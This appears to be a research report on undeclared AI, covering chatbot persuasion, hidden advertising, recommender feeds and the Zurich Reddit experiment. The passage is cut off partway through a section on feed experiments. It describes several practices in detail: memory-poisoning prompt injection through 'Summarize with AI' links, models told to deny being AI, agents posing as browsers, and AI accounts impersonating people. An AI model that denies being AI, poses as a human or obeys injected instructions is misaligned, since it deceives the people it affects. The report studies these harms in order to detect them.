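# Undeclared AI in software, feeds and devices: how it could cause harm and what can detect it

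## What undeclared AI is and how its risks can be compared with a chatbot's

Undeclared AI is AI that affects people or systems without those affected being told about it. Examples include software that filters a company's email, orders a social media feed or finishes a half-typed sentence. A chatbot is different because whoever opens one knows that a machine will answer. Chatbots were also the most common answer when Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked 5,119 US adults which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. Chatbots were named by 29%, while no category for feeds, filters or recommendations reached 3%.

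### One day, one chatbot

Suppose an office worker, Dana, uses a chatbot once a day. In the morning her phone recognises her face, adjusts its brightness and shows a weather alert. A navigation app picks her route. At work a spam filter holds back a dozen messages but lets through one that a supplier's AI system wrote and sent under the supplier's name. Her email program suggests an ending for her reply and she accepts it. At lunch she asks a chatbot to explain a clause in her lease. Later she rings her bank, where software transcribes the call and analyses her behaviour. On the train home she reads a local news story that a language model partly wrote, then watches short videos picked by a recommender system (software that chooses and orders the items each user sees). Overnight her browser updates itself and, as Google's Chrome has done, downloads an AI model without asking.

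Dana encountered AI twelve times that day, though she would say she used it once. Most of the other eleven instances were unremarkable. In its guidelines on the transparency article of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2026) lists systems that fall outside the duty to tell people they are interacting with AI, including recommender systems, spam filters, text completion, biometric recognition, simple route planners and the behavioural analysis of customer calls.

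It is hard to establish how many people are in Dana's position. In a survey of 2,000 US adults for Samsung, Talker Research found that nine in ten use AI on their phones and only 38% realise it. But Samsung uses AI features to sell its phones, and the survey counted automatic brightness as AI, although a light sensor and a fixed rule are enough to provide it. In *Artificial intelligence in daily life*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) found that 79% of AI experts thought people in the US interact with AI several times a day or more, while only 27% of adults said they did so themselves. By February 2026, Pew Research Center put the public figure at 36%. The expert figure is an opinion about other people, not a measurement, but the experts' enthusiasm alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

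*The AI Invisibility Effect* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 1.48 million reviews of 422 mobile apps. AI features were present in 47.4% of the apps, and 11.9% of the reviews mentioned AI. These results are consistent with many users being unaware of the AI in their apps, but they don't prove it. Kraishan chose the apps, so the 47.4% reflects the study's design, and a reviewer who complains about a crash may know that the app contains AI.

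### Terms

An *embedded component* is a part inside a larger product that users do not address directly, such as a library, a ranking model or a background service. Some embedded components sit in *firmware*, the software built into a device that runs its hardware, usually beneath the operating system. A *conversational agent* is an AI system that a person knowingly addresses and that answers, such as a chatbot or a voice assistant. A customer who mistakes a synthetic voice on a support line for a person is dealing with undeclared AI, however fluent the conversation, because the customer does not know they are addressing an AI system. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) describe in *Disclosure by Design* how AI has moved out of dedicated websites and devices into phone lines and messaging services, where people have historically expected a human.

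An *AI agent* takes actions over several steps, such as running commands or sending messages, with little human direction. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it in much the same way. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, including a product only if it could make at least three tool calls on its own from a high-level instruction, change things on a computer as well as read them, and handle vague requests across related tasks.

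The same agent can be declared to one person and undeclared to another. The supplier who told an agent to write to Dana knew it was AI, but Dana did not. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the recipient of an agent's email is affected by it and may not know that AI is involved. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosure by default for 21 of the 30 agents they studied.

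The *software supply chain* is all the code, models, tools and update channels used to build and update a product. Dana's email program probably contains parts from dozens of suppliers, and its maker may not know which of those parts include a model. A *threat model* is a statement of who or what could cause harm, by what route and with what access, and who is defending against it.

### Invisible, unlabelled, or disclosed in the small print

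People use "hidden AI" for situations that call for different remedies. Some AI is fully invisible because it leaves nothing on the screen to examine. A spam filter keeps messages out of the inbox, and a feed shows no trace of the posts it ranked too low to appear. Labeling such a system takes some thought because there is no object to attach the label to.

In other cases people can see what the AI produced, but it isn't labelled. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) examines about 186,000 online articles from 1,500 US newspapers. The team ran them through Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text, which flagged 9.1% as partly or wholly AI-generated. They then read 200 of the flagged articles and found a disclosure in seven. At least one author is affiliated with Pangram's maker, which is a reason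 for caution, but a separate evaluation cited in the paper put the detector's false alarm rate at 0.08%. At that rate, about 150 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles would be false alarms. The detector cannot tell what the AI did in a mixed article, so some of the 9.1% may have had only light AI editing.

Some companies disclose their AI only in a document that hardly anyone opens, such as the terms of service. This lets them say truthfully that they told their users. For systems that interact directly with people, the European Commission considers disclosure insufficient if it appears only in terms and conditions or documentation, or if it is a blanket notice that a website's services "use AI". The facts are already public in these cases, so the remedy is to put them where people encounter the system. Under this report's definition, a notice does not count as telling the affected person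 if they had no realistic chance of seeing it.

In practice, the line between visible and invisible AI output is not always clear. In the summer of 2025, YouTube was using machine learning to sharpen and smooth some creators' short videos without telling them. The BBC's *How YouTube's secret AI edits could bend reality* (2025) describes changes that were barely visible without a side-by-side comparison. Most viewers probably watched the altered videos without noticing the changes.

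### Four sources of harm

A vendor can cause harm by pursuing its own interest, even when the product works as designed. YouTube's edits are a mild case. The company described them as an experiment in improving clarity, but creators objected that the result misrepresented them. Vendors also have reasons not to disclose AI. Kraishan found that apps with AI features had lower ratings, but that the relationship reversed when the analysis controlled for whether reviews mentioned AI and for other characteristics of the reviews. This is a correlation, but a product manager could easily take it as a reason not to mention the AI.

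AI agents are penalised more directly for declaring themselves. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, requested pages from the 10,000 most popular websites, once as an ordinary browser and once under the name that ChatGPT gives when it fetches a page for a user. With everything else held fixed, 21% of sites refused the declared AI, while only 0.5% refused a request in the name of a different browser, Firefox. Sites were much more likely to accept an agent that could prove its identity. A genuine vendor's fetcher received 77% of the pages that had been refused to an unproven copy. The penalty therefore falls mainly on honest agents without credentials, and the easiest way for their developers to avoid it is to have the agent pose as a browser.

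An outside attacker can get in through the software supply chain. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* names compromised development tools, tampered libraries and pre-trained models as the main routes. For example, a developer may download a model saved in pickle, a Python file format, and loading the file runs whatever code an attacker has put inside it. A model can also contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition, such as a particular sequence of words.

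Harm could also come from an AI system pursuing an aim that nobody gave it. "Pursuing" here describes what the computation does and doesn't imply intention, a caution that Staufer and colleagues attach to their own use of the word. How seriously to take this risk depends heavily on the component. A spam filter that sorts messages has no means of planning, but an AI agent with access to files, credentials and a network does, and it may run inside a product whose users have never heard of the agent.

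The remaining source is an optimiser, a system built to increase some number, whose side effects nobody intended. In a 2018 post quoted in The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), Mark Zuckerberg wrote that posts tend to attract more reactions the closer they come to breaking Facebook's rules, including from people who later say they disliked them. A ranking system that maximises engagement will therefore favour such posts unless engineers add a correction.

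The vendor's incentive to help detect harm depends on where the harm comes from. Vendors and users both want to stop an outside attacker, so the vendor has good reason to search its own logs. When the harm serves the vendor's own interest, the vendor has a motive not to share those logs. With side effects, the vendor's incentive is mixed, because it may be glad to fix them or may find them profitable.

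The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI differently, into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks. These categories suit a survey of what AI might do to a society, but they don't obviously cover a vendor that lawfully tunes a working product to its own advantage, which may be the most common case of undeclared AI.

### Six dimensions of comparison

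A chatbot and an embedded component can both change what someone buys, believes or votes for. They differ along at least six dimensions.

| Dimension | Meaning | Chatbot | Embedded component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Whether the person knows that AI is at work | Yes, by definition | Often not |
| Reach | People exposed per day | Those who open it | Everyone who uses the host product |
| Effect per exposure | Chance that one exposure changes a choice | Measurable in persuasion experiments | Probably small, and hard to isolate |
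| Ability to refuse | What it costs to avoid the AI | Closing the window | Often, giving up the product |
| Records left | What remains to examine afterwards | A transcript the user can reread | Logs on the vendor's side, if any |
| Ease of attribution | Whether anyone can trace a harm to its cause | Fairly easy | Hard, even for the vendor |

The table describes typical cases, and its row on reach is the most outdated. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, so a popular chatbot can now match the reach of all but the largest feeds.

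McClain and colleagues found that 59% of US adults feel they have little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, while 14% feel they have a good deal. These figures measure how people feel, but Dana's day suggests that the feeling is accurate. She could have skipped the chatbot without losing anything, but she could have avoided the bank's call analysis only by not calling the bank.

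Records and attribution are patchy even for AI agents, whose users know they are using AI. Of the 30 agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues, ten give users a detailed trace of each action, while twelve offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hits a limit. Seven publish stable names and network addresses that a website can check. Six present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, so their visits look like a human's in the server's records.

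### A rough estimate

Three quantities are enough for a first comparison of scale:

harm = N × e × T

N is the number of people exposed per day, e is the chance that a day's exposure changes a choice, and T is the number of days until someone notices. The result is a count of changed choices. All the figures below are invented.

| | N | e | Changed choices per day | T | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
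| Manipulative chatbot | 1 million | 0.001 | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Skewed ranking system | 100 million | 0.00001 | 1,000 | 365 | 365,000 |

The chatbot is a hundred times as persuasive per exposure and the ranking system reaches a hundred times as many people, so they do equal harm each day. Their total harm differs only because they take different amounts of time to detect. A user who gets strange advice from a chatbot can post a screenshot of it, so a crude manipulation could plausibly last ten days. Manipulation by a feed can take longer to detect because users cannot take a screenshot of a post it did not show them.

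The comparison depends on the inputs. If the chatbot also had 100 million users, its total would be 1 million and it would be the worse of the two. With its original audience, its effect per exposure would have to be 36.5 times larger to match the ranking system's total. The formula therefore shows when a weak influence can outweigh a strong one, but it does not establish that undeclared AI is more dangerous than chatbots.

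Simple addition also counts some people repeatedly, because a feed has largely the same users every day. This makes little difference if everyone is equally susceptible and each day is independent, since about 364,000 different people then account for the 365,000 changed choices. Suppose instead that only one user in a thousand is susceptible, with a 0.01 chance each day of having a choice changed. The total is the same, but it falls on about 97,000 people, many of them affected several times. The formula also gives every changed choice the same weight, whether it concerns a brand of soap or a medical treatment.

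Noticing a harm does not end it, so in some cases T should run until the repair. The Verge reported, from an internal Facebook document, that a fault introduced in 2019 had no noticeable effect until October 2021, when posts from repeat spreaders of misinformation began to gain views, by as much as 30%, instead of losing them. Engineers saw the surge that month but could not find the cause, and the problem flared up repeatedly. Even with full access to the code and the logs, they needed about five months to fix it, on 11 March 2022. By the engineers' account, the failure had exposed up to half of all News Feed views to possible harm. Meta, Facebook's parent company, said that the fault had no meaningful long-term impact on its metrics.

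Outsiders caught YouTube's edits sooner. Complaints appeared by June 2025, and the company confirmed the practice in August. The creators who complained knew what their own faces looked like and could compare the edited videos with their original recordings. Few people affected by undeclared AI have that advantage. A Facebook user in the winter of 2021, for example, had no correctly ranked copy of the feed to compare with the one on the screen.

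## Influence by chatbots, and what a label changes

Researchers have measured the persuasive power of chatbots far more thoroughly than that of any embedded component. The experiments are fairly simple to run. People state their opinion before and after talking to a chatbot, and researchers compare them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

### How far a conversation moves people

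In the largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, and the model argued for a side the researchers had chosen. The average condition moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move it by 15.9. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

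Some participants read a 200-word message written by a model instead of talking with it. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, so the message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. The message result is relevant to undeclared AI, which often produces text without holding a conversation.

In a second study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. The AI moved opinion by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for randomly recruited laypeople, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite debaters, who included four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for doing well. Some returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that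 showed them what the AI would have written in their place. They then moved opinion by 9.7 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

The AI also affected how much people gave to charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

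When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also couldn't detect any effect on a new donation decision. They leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the change, which matters because many people talk to a chatbot every day. An ordinary exchange probably has a smaller effect, because participants were paid for their time and talked about politics for a median of 14 minutes, which few people would choose to do with a chatbot.

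### What makes a model persuasive

In the 2025 experiments, giving a model information about the participant made it less than half a point more persuasive on average. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, but prompts and further training could add more. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than only telling the model to be persuasive.

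Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict which of at least a dozen candidate replies would shift opinion most, and used it to choose each reply. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as one version of the much larger GPT-4o. A developer could build a model of that size into another product and run it without involving a large AI company.

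The more factual claims a model made, the more persuasive it was and the less accurate it tended to be. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the facts-and-evidence prompt and 78% under other prompts. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since telling one model to make information up lowered its accuracy without increasing its persuasiveness. But people were bad at noticing falsehoods. In the 2026 study, their sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

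The AI's advantage over people seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

That result bears on AI that poses as a person. Nobody told participants in the 2026 study whether their partner was human, so the AI was technically undeclared, but a 300-word reply in under a second strongly suggests a machine. Participants rated the slowed-down version as more human-like, and it was about four points less persuasive. Someone who wants an AI to pass for a person in a live chat may therefore have to give up much of its persuasive advantage. This trade-off is smaller in email or on a forum, where nobody expects an instant answer.

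### Whether knowing helps

Disclosure rules rest partly on the idea that people will be more careful with a message if they know an AI wrote it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The message for each policy was always the same, and only the stated author varied. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest were given no author.

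The messages moved support by 9.74 points on average. Support was 0.11 points higher with the AI label than with no label, a difference well within chance (95% confidence interval: −1.73 to 1.96). The label could therefore have removed at most about a sixth of the effect. About 95% of participants who saw the AI label believed it, yet they rated the message as no less accurate than other groups did and were no less willing to share it. The exception was older participants, whom the messages moved about three points less with the AI label than with the human one.

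The test was narrow, because the label described the AI as an expert, which may have made it seem more credible, and few participants probably held firm views on the policies beforehand. Other experiments have had mixed results. According to a survey of the field, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), participants in one experiment thought a source less competent after learning that it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice. In another, arguments labelled as AI-written were significantly less persuasive than the same arguments under a human byline. On balance, a label seems more likely to lower people's opinion of the source than to stop the message from persuading them.

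Labels can also help in ways these experiments did not measure. Participants had agreed to read the message, whereas someone browsing the web can see a label and move on. A label also helps people who later suspect manipulation work out where to look. Labels could therefore reduce how many people are exposed, or how long a problem goes unnoticed, even if they did not change the effect of each exposure.

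### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used AI-powered accounts to join these discussions without telling the forum.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' draft abstract, says that language models wrote 16 candidate replies to a post, another model picked the winner in a knockout tournament, and an account published it after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. In one of three versions, a model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The researchers reviewed each comment for harmful content. The Decoder reports a total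 of 1,783 comments.

The forum's moderators disclosed the experiment in April 2025. They found that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. In their statement, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the moderators also said that the team switched from the arguments its ethics commission had approved to personalised ones without consulting the commission.

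The commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning. At first the university defended publication because it considered the insights important and the risks minimal. Reddit then threatened legal action, and the university told 404 Media that the results would not be published. According to SWI swissinfo.ch, the university also promised a stricter review process and consultation with online communities before future experiments. SWI reported concerns that profiling users might have broken data protection law.

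According to the draft abstract, personalised AI replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17%, and replies from a model trained on the forum's past successes 9%, compared with 3% for human replies. These figures are unreliable, partly because the analysis covers only 478 of the 1,061 posts the AI accounts commented on. The team discarded posts that someone later deleted. If the three groups were of similar size and none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, the AI's overall rate would fall from about 15% to under 7%.

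The comparison with humans is also loose. The team randomly assigned posts to the three versions of the AI, but people chose which posts to answer, and many probably wrote in haste. The AI still ranked near the top even among users with a long record of earning deltas. But some of its accounts had invented life stories, and a reply from a supposed abuse survivor may persuade because of who seems to be writing. A delta is also a public gesture, and nobody checked whether the poster still held the new view a week later. No account disclosed that it was AI, so the experiment cannot show how much the deception contributed, which is the largest gap for the question of disclosure.

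The study is better evidence about detection. The researchers report that no user raised the concern that AI had written the comments posted from the study's accounts during those four months, even though the forum's members read arguments closely. A person who gets bad advice from a declared chatbot at least knows that a chatbot produced it.

### Advertising inside the answer

A chatbot can be open about being AI and still influence its users without their knowledge. In Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people who regularly read ebooks chose a book from a large catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

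| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

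A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias score zero. When the chatbot tried to persuade without a label, 22.3% of participants noticed any bias.

The chatbot format alone made little difference, but instructing the chatbot to persuade made a large one. Measured from the 20% baseline, hiding the persuasion reduced the chatbot's influence by about half. Open labelling reduced it by about a seventh, which is small enough to be chance. A company that cared only about sales would have done better to label its sponsored books than to have the chatbot hide its persuasion.

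The label may have done so little because it was attached to the sponsored book, while much of the influence seems to have come from what the chatbot wrote about the other books. In the transcripts, sponsored books were most likely to be chosen when the chatbot described the others flatly or with caveats. This is a correlation, since the models chose their own tactics. The stakes were also low, and people buying a car or a pension might check more carefully.

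When offered a dollar in cash instead, participants were as willing to keep a book they had been steered towards as one they had found by searching. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion groups and barely changed in the search group. Most people still kept their book, perhaps because the chatbot had found them one they liked or because they disliked admitting a mistake.

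*Ads that Talk Back* (2024) studied chatbot advertising in everyday tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. Its 179 participants used a chatbot that gave ordinary answers, answers that mentioned products, or answers that mentioned products and carried a "Sponsored" icon. Between 67% and 88% of those who received advertising noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. About half of those shown the icon said they had not noticed it. Participants rated the GPT-4o version with unlabelled advertising as more credible than the version with none, and some mistook the brand mentions for references. Disclosure reduced their trust and their willingness to follow suggestions. This reaction was stronger than the one Salvi and colleagues found, but each group had only about 30 people, and most outcomes were self-reported.

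### Links that write to an assistant's memory

In those experiments, the chatbot's operator controlled the promotion, but an outside company can also try to insert its own. Many assistants save facts about a user for use in later conversations, and most accept web links that fill in a question in advance. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes how companies have combined the two features. A website offers a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. This is a form of *prompt injection*, in which someone places text where an AI system will read it, so that the system treats it as an instruction.

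Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in links that people had received by email. The companies were legitimate businesses in fields including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Some had used free software that adds such buttons to a site. The attempts worked better on some assistants than on others, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several of them in its own product, Copilot. Microsoft counted attempts, so its figures don't show how many people received a skewed recommendation.

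If an attempt succeeds, the user may see the recommendation weeks later, with no reason to connect it to the button. The assistant's maker may not know about the tampering either, but it has good reason to look, since an outsider is interfering with its product. The instruction is readable in the link, so an employer can search its email records for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". Users can open the assistant's settings and delete memories they don't recognise.

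### Asking the system whether it is AI

Gausen and colleagues propose that developers build disclosure into the model itself, so that it acknowledges being AI whenever someone sincerely asks. They propose this because website operators can omit a label and a phone call has nowhere to show one. Built-in disclosure would support the EU's legal duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. The model could still play a role, such as a maths tutor or a girlfriend, but it could not claim to be human.

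They tested six models in text conversations, using 20 versions of the question and 35 sets of background instructions. When instructed to be a helpful assistant, most of the models disclosed that they were AI almost every time, although one from the voice company Hume did so much less often. Giving the model a persona, such as a 20-year-old called Jane, reduced the rate to below 50% for most models. With an instruction never to admit to being AI, every model disclosed less than 1.5% of the time. Adding an instruction always to disclose when asked raised the rate, but it stayed below 25%.

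The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which newer systems have overtaken, so current rates may differ. The pattern is still a problem for the proposal, because a fraudster is the kind of operator who would instruct a model to deny being AI. Gausen and colleagues suggest training models to disclose that they are AI even when an operator tells them not to. This would protect only people who think to ask whether they are talking to an AI, and someone who hears what sounds like a relative pleading for ransom money is unlikely to ask.

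Users cannot ask most embedded components whether they are AI. A spam filter or a ranking model, for example, takes in messages or posts and returns a score. Asking a person can sometimes produce an honest answer that doesn't reveal the AI. When Dana rings her bank, the employee who answers can truthfully say that she is human while software analyses the call. If Dana replies to the supplier's AI-written email to ask who wrote it, her question may reach a member of staff who never saw the original. Even if a shopping chatbot disclosed that it was AI every time someone asked, its customers would still not know which books it had instructions to sell.

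## How ranking and recommendation shift people without a message

A recommender system can influence people without writing a message of its own, so its users have no claim to check.

### From candidate posts to a feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. The notes that X (2026) released with the May version describe a process that is broadly typical of large platforms:

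1. The system looks up which accounts the user follows and what the user has recently liked, answered or shared.
2. It gathers candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows. Others come from a search of the whole platform, in which one model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the system retrieves the closest matches.
3. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts.
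4. A model predicts how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions on each remaining post, such as replying, liking, lingering on it or reporting it.
5. The system combines the predictions into one score per post, lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly and sorts the posts by score.
6. The platform logs what the user does next. The log becomes part of the history in step 1, and engineers use such logs to train later versions of the model.

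The last step makes the process a loop, because the system uses people's clicks to choose what to show them next, and those clicks depend partly on what it showed them before.

### A small change of weights

The score in step 5 is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + …

P is the predicted chance of an action, and w is the weight the company gives to that action. Weights for blocking or reporting are negative. Here is an invented example with two posts and two actions:

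| | Chance of a reply | Chance of a like | Score if a reply weighs 10 and a like 1 | Score if a reply weighs 5 and a like 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Post B | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Post A might be a provocation that people argue with, and post B a photograph of a dog. The first set of weights ranks A above B, and the second reverses the order. The order flips when the weight of a reply falls below 7. The posts and the predictions are the same in both cases, so Dana could not tell from scrolling that the weights had changed.

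Twitter published its actual ranking weights in 2023, as part of a code release that Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, described as highly redacted. A like counted for half as much as a retweet, and a reply for many times more than either. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote that the weights were not in the code itself, because engineers adjust them so often that Twitter stored them separately. Twitter had already changed them once since the release. The code did show that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, although nobody outside the company could say how many extra readers that brought them.

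Narayanan was pleased that the 2023 formula did not seem to predict how long a user would linger on a post, because rewarding lingering promotes things people can't help staring at. X's current list of predicted actions includes it. The notes to the May version list which kinds of action count for or against a post, but not their weights. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* reported that the weights also appeared to be missing from the version released in January 2026. EU law requires platforms to explain their main ranking criteria, and outsiders can run test accounts, but neither would necessarily reveal that a weight had changed from 10 to 5.

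### Gaining by changing the users

Suppose a company judges its recommender by how well it predicts clicks. The system's score can rise because it gets better at predicting, or because its users become easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for any change that an algorithm's own behaviour causes in the data it later receives. For example, a feed full of inflammatory news might drive moderate readers away or change the interests of those who remain. The shift can also be welcome, as when a collision alarm changes driving data by preventing crashes.

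An incentive to change users can exist without affecting what a system learns. If training credits a recommendation only with the click that follows it, the system gets no credit for making the user more predictable next month. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden and tested what could make it affect learning.

In one test, a learner had to guess two random numbers each round. Both averaged zero, so the best guess for each was zero. But the researchers added a loophole that made one number perfectly predictable in the next round if the learner guessed more than 0.5 for the other. Ordinary training almost never led the learner to exploit it. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. When the groups were large, the learners often exploited the loophole, even though the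 measure of success had not changed.

Krueger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated news recommender. In the simulation, showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. With the outer loop, the recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Because they built these shifts into the simulation, it shows that a training method can amplify them but doesn't show how large they are on a real platform. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence, largely fixed the problem in the guessing test but not in the news recommender.

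*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared simulated recommenders that planned over many interactions with ones that planned only for the next. The study measured how engaging users found the recommended items, and how engaging they would have found the same items if they had kept their starting preferences.

| Recommender | Engagement | Engagement by starting preferences |
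|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Looks ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Looks ahead, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 |

In the simulation, the recommender that looked ahead increased engagement by 31%, largely by moving users towards preferences that made them more predictable. The content it showed them had about zero value by their original preferences. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by 30%, a loss that a company would probably not accept voluntarily. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a forward-looking system would gain from shifting preferences, and they note that this isn't true of every real setting.

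Considering only the next choice reduced the shift but did not eliminate it. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2024) models a recommender that treats preferences as fixed even though its recommendations change them. The more it relied on what it had already learned, instead of trying new things, the more it could polarise its users. A system can therefore change people even if its training never rewards it for doing so.

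### How far ahead deployed systems look

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that feeds already change people's preferences. In *Human Compatible*, he wrote that the way for a feed to maximise clicks is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* questioned this claim. It argued that changing what people want is hard, so any gain would be hard to distinguish from random variation and tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. It added that introducing someone to a new YouTube channel may change what they watch without changing what they want.

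Some real systems now optimise for outcomes much later than the next click, which weakens the objection. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system used by Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, and trained to shorten the time before users open the app again. The system sets eight ranking weights, each between 0 and 4, every time a user requests more videos. Two people can therefore have different weights at the same moment, and one person's can change within a single sitting, whereas the company in the example above chose one pair of weights for everybody.

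Pinterest also optimises for return visits. These are rare and come late, so in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for early behaviour that predicted them. They tried to predict which people who had been active at most one day a week would be active at least three days a week for the next two weeks. Saving images and exploring related ones in depth predicted this increase, while skimming many topics was linked to a lower chance of it once they accounted for how much each person had seen. Pinterest now rewards the ranking models for its home feed, search and notifications when their recommendations lead to behaviour that predicts return visits.

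Neither company reported measuring whether its users' preferences changed. People may have come back because the recommendations got better. The gains at Kuaishou were also small. After about 100 days, users of the new system opened the app 0.45% more often than users of the old one. This fits the view that there is little to gain from changing people, although a small effect on a very large audience could still matter.

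Long-term pressure can also come from the people who run a system. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) suggests that repeatedly retraining and tuning a short-term recommender could favour whatever raises profits in the long run, including manipulation. Engineers who try many versions and keep the ones that bring users back are doing by hand roughly what the outer loop did in Krueger and colleagues' tests, and they can do it without knowing why those versions work.

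### Experiments on real feeds

The most direct evidence that ranking changes people comes from experiments that alter real feeds. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports one such experiment, run without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American X users installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed and sent it to a server, where a language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

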